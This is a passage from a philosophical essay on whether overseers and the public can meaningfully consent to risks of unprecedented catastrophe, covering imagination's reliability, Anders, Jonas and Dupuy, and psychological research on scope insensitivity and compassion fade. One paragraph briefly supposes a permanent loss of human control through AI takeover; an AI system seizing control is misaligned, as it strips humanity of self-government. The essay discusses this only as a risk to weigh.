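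Defenders of imagination usually start from everyday cases, such as picturing two more glasses poured from a bottle to judge whether there is enough wine left. Myers describes Kind's account of when this works. The imaginer must start from the world as it is (the reality constraint) and follow the consequences of any change she imagines (the change constraint). Kind compares such imagining to a computer simulation. If a simulation of the weather can justify a belief about tomorrow's rain, she argues, a simulation in someone's head can justify a belief too. Her main examples are the inventor Nikola Tesla, who said he built and ran machines in his mind, and Temple Grandin, who tests the cattle-handling equipment she designs by visualizing it in use.

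Myers also argues that if imagination couldn't justify beliefs, many ordinary beliefs would be unjustified, because people often rely on imagination to judge where things will fit, how objects will move and what others are feeling. Few critics of imagination want to accept that conclusion.

Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, answer with evidence from psychology. Many people, including some who have studied physics, predict that a ball shot out of a curved tube will keep curving, but it goes straight. In one study, people watched two objects collide and judged which was heavier. As many as 95% were right in some cases where both objects had been moving, but fewer than 30% were right in some cases where one had been standing still. These are simple mechanical events, much like the ones that defenders of imagination use as examples.

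Tesla's record is not as good as he claimed either. He wrote that his early ideas were "almost as a rule delusive", and he spent years on wireless power systems that never worked. He blamed the early failures on his limited knowledge of principles, although the pictures in his mind had been clear. This fits Kinberg and Levy's main argument, a dilemma about constraints. If an imaginer knowingly follows sound principles, the principles justify her conclusion and imagination is just where she does the reasoning. Similarly, we don't call the answer to a sum worked out on paper "knowledge via paper". If she doesn't knowingly follow any principles, the only reason to trust her imagination is its track record, which is patchy.

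Myers thinks the dilemma misses its target, since imagination can justify a belief even if reasoning could have justified the same belief without it. He also cites opposing evidence, including an experiment in which people judged whether a wide or a narrow glass must tilt further before water spills. Those told to imagine tilting the glasses did better than the rest. People also make fewer errors when a problem comes in a familiar setting, and many studies find that they improve with practice. Myers concludes that nobody can say how reliable imagination is in general, because too much depends on the subject, the setting and the imaginer's knowledge. He says Kinberg and Levy accept this.

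Imagination is an especially unreliable guide to an unprecedented catastrophe, because the setting is unfamiliar, nobody can practise and check the results, and people have little knowledge to constrain what they imagine. People are also poor at predicting their own feelings, and they tend to project their present state, such as hunger or thirst, onto imagined situations. An overseer who imagines the end of civilization while sitting in a comfortable office may well project some of that comfort onto it. So even if Kind and Myers are right about imagination in general, an overseer who cannot imagine such a catastrophe loses little evidence about it. She would lose more if she could no longer use imagination to think of possibilities at all, a role that Kinberg and Levy accept for it.

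None of this quite refutes premise 3. Kinberg and Levy's evidence is about tubes and collisions, not what grief is like, and they deliberately leave knowledge of other minds aside. A defender of the premise could also say that imagining is part of what understanding means, whether or not it is good evidence, just as a person who has never seen red doesn't fully understand what red is. Error rates can't disprove this, but the defender then has to explain why consent requires this sort of understanding.

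### Four outcomes

A person has a descriptive grasp of an outcome if they know what would happen, to whom, and how bad it would be, and can reason about it. They have an imaginative grasp if they know what it would be like to live through it. People often have a descriptive grasp of things they can't picture. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition*, Kind quotes the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, who says that while reading *The Lord of the Rings* he can imagine that elves live forever, though not with mental images, since "it would take too long".

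Anyone who agrees to a major operation accepts some chance of dying. Dying may involve some experience, and the judge who ruled on the Jehovah's Witness boy thought the boy had to grasp its pain and fear. But unless there is an afterlife, being dead involves no experience to imagine. If valid consent required imagining being dead, no patient could validly consent to dangerous surgery. She can still understand what she would lose, such as the chance to see her children grow up.

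Billions of people might experience dying in a human extinction, but nobody would experience the world afterward. A person who tries to picture that world may see empty streets and overgrown houses, though nobody would be there to see them. Since there would be no experience of living in that world, not knowing what it would be like cannot be a gap in anyone's understanding. Extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive mainly because no later generations would exist, and an overseer can understand that without picturing it.

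Premise 3 is more plausible for life after a collapse of civilization, because the survivors might have to live that way for decades. Yet people alive today have been through much of what it would involve, including hunger, cold, untreated illness and the fear of armed strangers, so Kind's scaffolding has plenty of experience to build on. But some of it would be new. People in a famine today can hope for help from elsewhere, and after a global collapse there might be none. The survivors' values might also change, and children born afterwards might find their lives normal.

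The fourth outcome is a permanent loss of human control, such as the AI takeover that Häggström fears. This could mean almost anything from slaughter to comfortable captivity. If it was comfortable, everyone might say after a few generations that they were content, like the vampires with their 0% regret rate. Someone who cares about humanity governing itself could believe them and still think that something terrible had happened. Imagining their daily lives accurately wouldn't settle the matter, and a pleasant picture might distract her from it. Her real difficulty is getting a description of the outcome, because nobody can say in any detail what such an AI would do.

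### What approval needs

A person can know that an outcome is terrible without knowing what it is like, and knowing that it is terrible is enough to refuse it. To approve a risk of it, an overseer must also have some idea of how terrible it is, because she has to weigh it against the benefits. Being able to imagine the outcome might help her judge this. Someone who has never been in severe pain could know all the medical facts about it and still underestimate how bad a year of it would be.

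An overseer, though, can learn much of what she needs to know from other people's reports. Paul objected that a person who relies on such reports gives up authorship of her own life. But an overseer who approves a risk to the public is mainly deciding about other people's lives. If she relied on how a collapse would feel to her, she would be using one person's reactions to decide for millions, when famine survivors' accounts of hunger are much better evidence.

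Reports may still leave something out. The philosopher Fiona Woollard argues in *Mother Knows Best* that it is hard to convey what pregnancy is like to people who have never been pregnant. If the same is true of famine or war, an overseer who reads survivors' accounts will miss part of what the survivors know. That would be a reason to give them a say in the decision as well as asking them for evidence.

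Paul limits her argument by setting aside reasons for or against having a child that have nothing to do with what parenthood is like, such as its effect on the environment. She says a version of the argument still holds when people consider such reasons, unless these are supposed to "swamp" the value of the experience. In the case of extinction they clearly do, because what the catastrophe would be like for the overseer is a tiny part of what is at stake. Villiger makes the general point that people can't know the subjective value of a transformative outcome in advance, but can assess everything else about it without a mental simulation.

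Members of the public are in a different position, because life after a collapse would be their own. As Jacobs worries, they might permit the risk without being able to weigh it fully by their own values. But they can use the values they have now, as Kious and colleagues suggest, and most people's values give them strong reasons to avoid a collapse. An overseer therefore shouldn't dismiss their refusal on the grounds that they don't know what life after a collapse would be like.

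The overseer's own understanding also depends on the kind of catastrophe. An official who approves a 1% chance of extinction can understand a description of that outcome well without being able to imagine it. If the same technology carries a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, she understands the risk much less well, because "loss of control" covers outcomes that differ enormously in how bad they are. She would need to know which of them she was accepting, and she couldn't learn that by vividly imagining any one of them.

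## Why did philosophers of the nuclear age think imagination had fallen behind technology?

Premise 4 of the main argument is that nobody can adequately represent an unprecedented catastrophe. Its fullest defence comes from Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis. The news of Hiroshima left him unable to write about the bomb for years. In a 1982 recollection quoted on the website Aphelis, he describes his first attempt as little more than a confession that people cannot picture what they have produced. He developed this idea into a theory in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) and in a newspaper essay the following year.

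### The Promethean gap

Anders thought that people can make almost anything, but can imagine much less and feel less still. Anders (1957), in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, puts rough figures on this. At best a person can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but destroying 100,000 people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". He thought earlier generations had assumed that imagination went further than reality, and that technology had reversed this. He called the gap between what people make and what they can imagine or feel the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire in Greek myth. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, points out that Anders found the same gap between knowledge and conscience, and thought the capacity to bear responsibility had fallen behind too.

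The gap worried Anders because he thought imagination and feeling keep people from doing harm. Someone who plans a murder may picture the victim and lose heart. Nobody pictures 100,000 victims, so the person who releases the bomb feels no such resistance. "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance," he writes. *Was tun mit unseren Gefühlen?* (Bösel, 2018) retells Anders's example of a bomber pilot. An interviewer asked the pilot what he had been thinking about during his flight, and he said he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

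Anders called deeds of this kind "supraliminal", meaning too large to register, as a subliminal sound is too faint to hear. According to Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, Anders thought that Auschwitz and Hiroshima both seem unreal when considered in isolation. He looked for an explanation in what they had in common, which was modern technology and the division of labour behind it.

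If Anders is right, premise 4 is true when "adequately" means feeling an outcome in proportion to its size. But he values feeling mainly as a brake on action, and a person can understand what she is doing without that brake. His argument therefore doesn't show that an unmoved overseer fails to understand what she signs. It gives us a reason to trust her signature less, because she lacks one of the things that normally stop people from doing terrible things.

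Another of Anders's arguments would support premise 4 even if "adequately" meant only getting the main facts right. He says people misclassify the bomb by calling it a weapon. A weapon is a means to some end, but using the bomb could destroy every end anyone might have. An official who classes it with pistols has made a factual mistake about what she is approving. However, this mistake is fairly easy to correct, since Anders explains it in a page or so and a reader who follows him no longer makes it.

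### The people in command

Anders insists that the gap is the same for everyone. He says the people who control the bomb "are fundamentally incompetent" too, and that this is not their fault. In the 1956 book he writes that nobody is immune, whatever their rank.

Anders blames the division of labour for hiding this. People assume that every problem belongs to some field of experts, and that the bomb belongs to politicians and the military. A citizen who thinks she is not permitted to meddle soon concludes that she does not need to meddle or be afraid. He argues that no group can claim to be the only competent one when the end of the world is at stake, and that everyone has the same right and duty to raise a warning.

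Calling officials "incompetent" is too strong if the word covers everything they do. A general knows far more than most citizens about how warheads fail and how long a missile takes to arrive. But Anders's argument only needs the claim that promotion does not enlarge anyone's imagination, which is plausible. If that is true, premise 4 holds for both the cleverest overseer and the public. The reason to ask the public is then that their lives are at risk, since they can imagine no more than officials can.

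Anders also saw that conscience may not help a high official in the atomic field, who would find hardly anything evil if he examined his motives in the usual way. Anders tells him to examine his instruments instead, and to have only those whose built-in "maxims" he could adopt as his own. For a bomb, the official would ask whether he could accept killing everybody in a city as his own aim. He can answer no without picturing any of the dead, so the test works even if he cannot imagine what the bomb would do. It works best for things with one obvious purpose, such as bombs, and is much less useful for a power station or a laboratory, where the catastrophe would be an accident.

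### Can people stretch their imaginations?

Anders wanted people to close the gap by widening their "moral fantasy" until they could grasp the enormity of what they do. Bösel explains that Anders thought this was possible because feelings have a history and art can create new ones. He thought nobody would know the particular feeling of Giorgione's paintings without having seen them, and that a Bruckner symphony makes the listener's soul larger than she could make it herself. He therefore proposed exercises in feeling, which he compared to the techniques of mystics, but he gave no instructions for the exercises because he thought nobody could put them into words.

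This remedy casts doubt on premise 4. Anders calls the limit only "allegedly unbreakable", and if people can break it, the premise should say that few people represent such catastrophes adequately, not that nobody can. A defender of the premise could reply that the exercises would never stretch anyone's imagination far enough. If training let a person imagine a thousand deaths instead of ten, eight billion deaths would still be eight million times as many as she could imagine. Nobody could check whether the training had worked, either.

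Some of the gap is also older than Anders's history suggests. He concedes that sympathy has always lagged behind people's other abilities, perhaps for evolutionary reasons. At Cannae in 216 BC, Hannibal's army killed tens of thousands of Romans in a day, and presumably none of his men could mourn them all. But that took an army, and most of the killers had to face the people they killed, which a bomber crew does not have to do. The limit on human feeling may have stayed fairly constant while killing has become easier.

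Anders's figures of one and ten are not measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the gap he describes. We can count how many people a bomb would kill, but it is much less clear what it means to imagine ten deaths, or how we would tell whether someone had imagined ten or eleven. Feeling is easier to study, since psychologists can check whether people's distress or donations rise with the number of victims. Such experiments might show that feeling levels off, but not how much a person ought to feel. Anders seems to assume that remorse should grow with the number of dead. Yet a person who felt 100,000 times a murderer's remorse could hardly function, let alone make a careful decision about a dangerous technology.

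### Jonas and the use of fear

Anders wanted people to be more afraid. "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself," he wrote (quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene*, 2024). His friend Hans Jonas (1903–1993), whom he had met when both were students in the 1920s, turned fear into a method. Grelz (2025) reports in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* that Jonas once wrote to Anders to apologize for positioning himself too close to Anders's arguments.

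Jonas (1980) argues in *Technology and Responsibility* that people's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results, so recognising their own ignorance becomes part of their duty. In his main book on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he requires that the effects of people's actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". To follow this rule, people need some idea of what genuine human life is and what would destroy it.

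Jonas thinks fear can help people find out what they value. He calls this the heuristics of fear, where a heuristic is a method of discovery. *Heurystyka strachu* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) summarizes the idea as recognising what matters when we perceive that it is at stake. For example, a woman who has never wondered whether parents should choose their children's personalities might picture a world where parents order personalities from a catalogue, and be appalled. She learns something about what she values from her reaction. Distant dangers rarely frighten anyone unprompted, so Jonas thinks people have a duty to picture the danger first and then summon a feeling that fits it.

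Jonas also has a rule for conflicting forecasts. When technology threatens people or the environment, he favours the prophecy of doom over the prophecy of hope, according to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014). One reason is that we might lose everything by ignoring a true alarm, but only some progress by heeding a false one. Jonas's predictions have a practical purpose, as *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books explains. He defends alarmists whose disasters never arrive by saying that "to have been wrong may have been their merit", since people may have listened to them.

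Jonas's method requires less imagination than Anders's. A frightened overseer can refuse a technology once she sees that it endangers something nobody should gamble with, even if her feelings are not proportionate to eight billion deaths. But the method gives her no comparable way to approve one.

Jonas's rule may forbid too much, since someone can tell a story in which almost any activity ends in disaster. If the rule ignored probability, it would forbid even crossing the street, which in Häggström's example has a minuscule chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Jonas could reply that the rule applies only to credible threats to the permanence of genuine human life. This would allow nearly everything people do, but "credible" would need a definition, and people could still disagree widely about what "genuine" means.

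Jonas's rule is harder to apply when there are prophecies of doom on both sides. Suppose one expert warns that research on dangerous viruses will cause a pandemic that ends civilization, and another warns that without the research nobody will be able to stop a natural pandemic from ending it. Because the rule gives doom more weight than hope, an overseer who followed it would have to both forbid the research and fund it. To decide, she would have to compare how likely and how bad the two disasters are, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule therefore helps most when a technology offers large benefits but refusing it threatens nobody's survival.

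### Manufactured fear

Deliberately producing fear is also politically dangerous. Dinneen discusses passages in which Jonas suggests that an ecological crisis might require tyranny or a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood told for the good of the city. Dinneen defends him by reading these suggestions as part of the heuristics of fear, meant to alarm readers into changing willingly before force is the only option left.

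That may be what Jonas intended, but an overseer who told the public a noble lie could not then appeal to their consent. Millum and Bromwich hold that someone who controls what a person knows has taken over part of her decision. They are writing about people who consent, but a public that refuses because of a lie has also lost control of its decision.

Anders was uneasy about something similar. Bösel notes that Anders described Nazi propaganda as the production of feelings on a colossal scale, yet wanted to produce feelings himself. Bösel defends him by arguing that the Nazis wanted particular feelings, such as pride and enthusiasm, and suppressed others, whereas Anders wanted to make people able to feel more. It would also help if people who frighten the public used only true statements. A warning about a real 1% chance of extinction may be terrifying, but it leaves people better informed.

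### Knowing and not believing

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not act, because they do not believe what they know. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, Bergson was struck by how easily it became real. Dupuy thinks that often nobody can believe in a catastrophe beforehand, yet it soon seems part of the normal order of things once it has happened.

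Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty should not delay measures against grave damage. Dupuy's main objection is that the real obstacle to such measures is disbelief, not uncertainty. He cites a researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist.

Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, takes his remedy from a story by Anders. Noah has grown tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if mourning a relative. A crowd gathers and asks who is dead. He tells them that they are the dead, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

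Dupuy proposes that everyone think as Noah speaks, an approach he calls enlightened doomsaying. People ordinarily picture the future as a tree with many branches, so they can always hope to be on a branch without the catastrophe. In what Dupuy calls "projected time", there is only one future, and it is fixed. People imagine themselves after the catastrophe, looking back on the present.

If the prophecy makes people build the ark, they survive and the prophecy was false, but if it was always going to be false, they had no fixed catastrophe to fear. Dupuy's solution to this paradox is to say that prevention will succeed "barring an accident", and to give the accident a very small probability, ε. Because the catastrophe remains part of the future with probability ε, people keep preventing it with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, nothing in the future would frighten them and the deterrence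 would fail.

Some of this is common sense. A town maintains its flood walls because it thinks a flood could still come, and it might stop if it became certain that none would. But to explain this, we need only treat the flood as one branch in a tree of possible futures. Dupuy denies that ε is such a branch, and compares the two outcomes to superposed states in quantum mechanics. He does not explain very clearly why a flood with a tiny weight in a fixed future should frighten people more than an ordinary small chance of one.

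*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) quotes Dupuy as saying that a metaphysics need only be consistent and "not true, but useful", but questions whether his is useful. For projected time to work, people must agree on a picture of the future and coordinate their actions around it. Companies that profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in, and some rich people may be planning to sit out the disaster in bunkers, which may discourage anyone who notices.

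An overseer faces a more basic problem with treating extinction as a fixed future. If she has to decide whether a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable, this approach makes her treat that chance as a certainty. She would refuse a 1% risk for the same reason as a 50% risk. Doomsaying might get people to guard against a catastrophe, but it cannot help them decide whether to accept a risk, because they need to know how large the risk is.

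### What the three diagnoses predict

Anders, Jonas and Dupuy overlap a good deal. Anders also complains that people do not fear enough, and Dupuy borrows from the other two. But their main diagnoses lead to different expectations about people who have been told the facts.

| Diagnosis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot imagine it (Anders) | Feeling stops keeping pace after a few deaths, among officials as much as anyone | Officials or trained people whose feelings do keep pace |
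| People do not fear it (Jonas) | Those who deliberately picture the loss become more cautious and clearer about what they value | People who picture it and choose exactly as before |
| People do not believe it (Dupuy) | More information changes little, and action comes only after the disaster | Communities that act on a forecast of something that has never happened |

Dupuy's prediction is the easiest to check against history, and it is too sweeping. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent billions correcting software that might misread the date in the year 2000, before any disaster happened. He could reply that programmers knew how to fix the problem, so the case fits the finding that people recognise risks they think they can solve. If so, we should expect disbelief mainly about catastrophes that have no known remedy.

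Dupuy's diagnosis is also the most damaging to consent. An overseer who cannot feel the scale of an extinction may still meet Faden and Beauchamp's standard, but one who does not believe extinction could really happen fails it, even if she can recite the probability. If the chance is 1%, she is right to think the catastrophe probably won't happen, and her consent is defective only if she treats that chance as zero.

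### Does a universal limit excuse particular people?

Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, admires Anders but thinks his theory obscures the role of class and capitalism. Anders wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey suggests that attributing the trouble to how human beings are made leaves out competition, profit and the people who decide which technologies to build.

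Munster and Sylvest read Anders more favourably, as trying to expose the power dynamics of the nuclear age and how people hid them. His attack on experts who claim the bomb as their own business supports this reading. But Dawsey is right that the Promethean gap alone cannot explain why some people approve a risk and others oppose it, since they all share the same limited imagination. A board member who expects to make a fortune from a new product, for example, also has a motive not to think about the worst outcome.

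An overseer's inability to imagine a catastrophe does not excuse her for approving the risk. Anders says it is nobody's fault that they cannot imagine what they do, but he also says that people commit "criminal negligence" when they know how far their actions reach and carry on as if they did not. A driver is not to blame for being unable to see the road in thick fog, but she is to blame if she notices the fog and keeps driving at full speed. Similarly, "nobody could have imagined it" would be a poor defence for an overseer who gave her approval after learning that she could not picture the catastrophe.

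## Do feelings keep pace with the number of lives at stake?

Anders guessed that a person could repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten. Psychologists have looked for such limits by varying the number of victims in a story and recording how people feel, how much they would give, or how highly they rate a rescue. These experiments are relevant to premise 4 of the main argument if "adequately" means feeling an outcome in proportion to its size. Nearly all find that responses do not keep pace with the number of victims, but the results differ on whether people respond a little more to larger disasters, about the same, or less.

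### From Hiroshima to statistics

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied survivors of Hiroshima, who said they had very quickly "ceased to feel". In 1967 he named this "psychic numbing". The numbing was useful at the time, because rescue workers could not have kept going if they had responded fully to everyone dying around them.

The psychologist Paul Slovic applies the term to people who were nowhere near the disaster. In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (Slovic, 2006), he argues that decent people keep ignoring genocide because large numbers fail to produce feeling. In his view, feelings evolved to protect people and their small groups from dangers they could see, so a distant massacre hardly registers. He retells a story by the writer Annie Dillard, who told her seven-year-old daughter that it was hard to imagine 138,000 people drowning, as had happened in Bangladesh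 in 1991. The girl said it was easy, but there were no people in the picture she described: "Lots and lots of dots in blue water."

The survivors Lifton studied felt too much and then stopped feeling, whereas someone who reads a statistic, such as an overseer reading "eight billion deaths" in a report, may never have felt anything. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, therefore use a separate term, "psychophysical numbing", for a dulled sense of quantity. They think Lifton's kind of numbing protects people, but psychophysical numbing may lead to bad decisions.

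### Three claims about numbers

Writers on numbing often treat three different claims about how people value lives as the number at risk grows as if they were one. In the table, preventing one death is worth 1 unit. The "rising ever more slowly" column uses square roots, and the figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

| People at risk | In proportion | Rising ever more slowly | Flat | Falling |
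|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |

If value is proportional to the number of lives, its graph is a straight line. When each additional life adds less value than the one before, the graph rises steeply at first and then gradually flattens, but never stops rising. Researchers find curves of this shape for brightness and loudness, and usually write them as ψ = kφ^β, where φ is the size of the stimulus, ψ is the strength of the sensation, k is a constant and β is normally less than 1. If β is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

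Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars, and the exponent β was 0.32. At that value, a war that killed nine times as many people as another would seem about twice as large. They write "three times", but that would need an exponent of 0.5. If the same curve held for Häggström's two cases, eight billion deaths would seem roughly 950 times as large as four deaths, instead of two billion times. Nobody has tested the curve near that range, so this only illustrates how strongly a low exponent compresses large numbers.

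The compression also depends on how the numbers are presented. When the researchers gave the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional.

The extreme form of scope insensitivity is a flat response, in which people value an outcome about the same whatever its size. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) mentions an experiment in which people who saw photos of pandas gave about as much to help one panda as to help four. Compassion fade is a falling response, in which sympathy or help drops as the number in need rises.

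Concern that grows more slowly than the number of lives at stake is still growing, though it is easy to mistake this for a decline. Someone who would pay £100 to save one person and £1,000 to save a hundred would pay only £10 per life in the second case, but she still cares more about the hundred than about the one.

If an overseer's concern rises slowly with the number of lives at stake, she still treats a larger catastrophe as worse, but not by enough. If her concern stays flat, she treats the loss of a city and the loss of humanity alike. If it falls, she might take more care to protect one child than to protect eight billion people.

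### Saving the same number from a larger crowd

If each additional death adds less to a disaster's badness than the one before, saving the same number of people should seem less valuable in a larger disaster. On the square-root curve, cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 removes about 13 units of badness, while cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000 removes less than 2.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this on 54 students, who imagined they were officials of a small developing country. Two of the programmes they considered would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each programme against programmes for roads and jobs, rather than against each other, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small camp's programme averaged 0.45 and the large camp's −0.20. When the researchers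 then asked them to compare the two camps directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller one, even though nearly all had just agreed that both programmes would save the same number.

In a second study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59%.

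The students don't seem to have had a sensible reason for their answers, such as the danger of riots when a little water arrives in a huge camp. Only one person in the first study mentioned riots. Seven mentioned reinfection, and some of them thought it was a reason to help the larger camp.

In a third study, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two thirds required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was far lower, at 100 lives.

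Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. Both replications of the plane study succeeded, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 in the original. But all three replications of the first study found the opposite of the original result, with effects of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 in favour of saving 4,500 people out of 250,000.

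These reversals are hard to dismiss because the samples were far larger than 54 students and the same result appeared three times. Their cause is less clear. Perhaps a huge camp sounds like the greater emergency when the alternative is a new road, while a question about "benefit" draws attention to how much of the problem a plane would solve. Ziano and colleagues discuss the comparison procedure, people's political views and their knowledge as possible causes. Whatever the cause, people's answers cannot simply follow one fixed curve, because the same two camp sizes produced opposite preferences.

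### One child or several

The evidence for compassion fade comes mostly from research on charity. In an experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people could donate up to $5 of what they had just earned. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl from Mali, while others read statistics about millions of hungry Africans. Those who read only about Rokia gave much more. This is the identifiable-victim effect, a greater willingness to help a particular person than to help statistical victims. A third group read both. According to Slovic, they gave $1.43 on average, not reliably more than the $1.14 from people who saw only the statistics.

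Västfjäll and colleagues looked for the number of children at which concern begins to fade, and thought it was two. They showed 208 Swedish students Rokia alone, a boy called Moussa alone, or both children, and asked how much of 70 Swedish crowns they would give. The students offered 37.7 crowns to one child and 26.3 to the pair. When 168 other students gave real money, the gap was much smaller: they gave 24.5 crowns to one child and 21.5 to the pair. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that people give more to two children. In a third experiment, each student saw groups of different sizes, and donations fell from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two, and further for eight.

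Even a small fall is striking, because two hungry children need about twice as much food as one. But Västfjäll and colleagues mainly measured how good people felt about donating. In the third experiment, they recorded activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling. A donor might grieve more for two children than for one and still get less satisfaction from a gift that seems too small for both.

The largest review of this research, *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), reports similar results. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, covering 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. It found that larger groups of victims reduced both people's intention to help and the help they gave. Larger groups also reduced the good feeling people expected from helping and the difference they thought they could make. The review found no significant effect on empathetic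 concern, the closest of these measures to compassion.

This makes the finding harder to apply to an overseer, who is not deciding whether to donate and has no obvious warm glow to lose as more people are put at risk. If compassion fade is mostly about the rewards of charity, we may learn little from it about how people respond to a catastrophe they are about to permit.

### The effect that did not come back

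The evidence for the identifiable-victim effect has become much weaker. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues and found an effect size of 0.000, with a confidence interval reaching only to 0.003. They also reanalysed the experiments in an earlier meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. After they corrected for this bias, the average effect almost vanished.

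René Bekkers and colleagues released a broader check on charity research in July 2026. They found that about 60% of replications reached the same conclusion as the original study, according to *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026). The identifiable-victim effect failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the result. Bekkers and colleagues also warn that meta-analyses of published studies probably overstate effects, which is a reason to trust the 2019 review somewhat less.

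One finding that held up is "unit asking", in which a fundraiser asks donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help. People can apparently scale up their response to one person, at least when prompted.

These failures count against the claim that concern falls as the number of victims rises, but they do not show that it rises in proportion. A null result in such an experiment means that people gave about the same amount to one hungry girl as to a crisis affecting millions. They showed no preference for the single victim, but they were still very insensitive to scale.

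### Judging options side by side

Most of the experiments that found compassion fade used separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one appeal. Someone who reads about eight children has nothing to compare them with and may not know whether eight is a lot. In joint evaluation, people see several options side by side, so they can easily compare the numbers.

Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, studied donations on the fundraising website GoFundMe, where donors can compare many appeals, and found that campaigns for several people attracted more money than campaigns for one. Real donations are much better evidence than students' answers to a questionnaire, but the comparison is less controlled than an experiment. A campaign for a family may reach more relatives and friends than a campaign for one person, and so raise more money whatever strangers feel. Vuković (2025), summarizing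 the research for charities, puts the best number at about five or six beneficiaries when donors compare appeals, and recommends showing a single person when they see only one appeal.

*Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide* describes an online game in which the number of people helped also had a large effect. In the game, 257,000 people in 203 countries made more than 2.7 million decisions. On average, helping at least three strangers had a stronger pull than even the strongest pull of giving to oneself, and helping six had a stronger pull than giving to a relative. The identifiable-victim effect often reversed depending on which materials players saw.

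In the third study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, the same change occurred within one group of students. After setting their minimum numbers on separate pages, the students saw all three treatments together. The treatment for the disease with the most victims would save 20,000 lives, or 7% of the victims, and the treatment for the one with the fewest would save 10,000, or 67%. Most students now ranked the treatments by how many lives they saved, and about 16% ranked them by the percentage of victims saved.

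An overseer usually decides on one application at a time, which is called separate evaluation. She may therefore be less sensitive to the size of a catastrophe than if she compared proposals with different death tolls.

### Unable to feel, or unwilling to

Researchers who believe in compassion fade disagree about its cause. Slovic and others think the capacity to feel is limited, and that one person engages it more strongly than a crowd does. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne think a crowd can provoke strong feelings, but people dampen them because they expect helping to be expensive or upsetting.

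The two explanations differ on whether an official is responsible for feeling too little about a million deaths. If her capacity to feel is limited, she cannot help it, but if she damps her feelings down, she has some control and we could reasonably expect her to stop. Cameron has drawn the hopeful conclusion that people can choose to feel more compassion for mass suffering, much as Anders thought people could stretch their moral imaginations.

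Cameron and Payne's best-known evidence is a 2011 experiment in which 120 people read about either one or eight children in Darfur. Half of them knew they would later have to say how much they would donate, and this half felt more compassion for one child than for eight. The others, who expected only to rate their feelings, felt more for the eight. We would expect this if people suppress compassion when it might cost them money.

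*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and did not find the pattern. Participants felt slightly more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been told to expect a donation question. Their mood also worsened more after they saw eight. The amounts they would hypothetically give did not differ significantly.

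Hagman and colleagues also found that the warning about donations had not worked very well. A third of the people who were warned did not expect the question, and well over half of those who were not warned expected it anyway, presumably because pictures of starving children usually come with a request for money. When the researchers regrouped people by what they had expected, the pattern from 2011 still did not appear.

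Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, who helped run this test, are leading defenders of the limited-capacity explanation, so they had an interest in seeing the rival account fail. But compassion did not fade at all in their experiment, so the result cannot show why compassion fades and does not support their explanation either.

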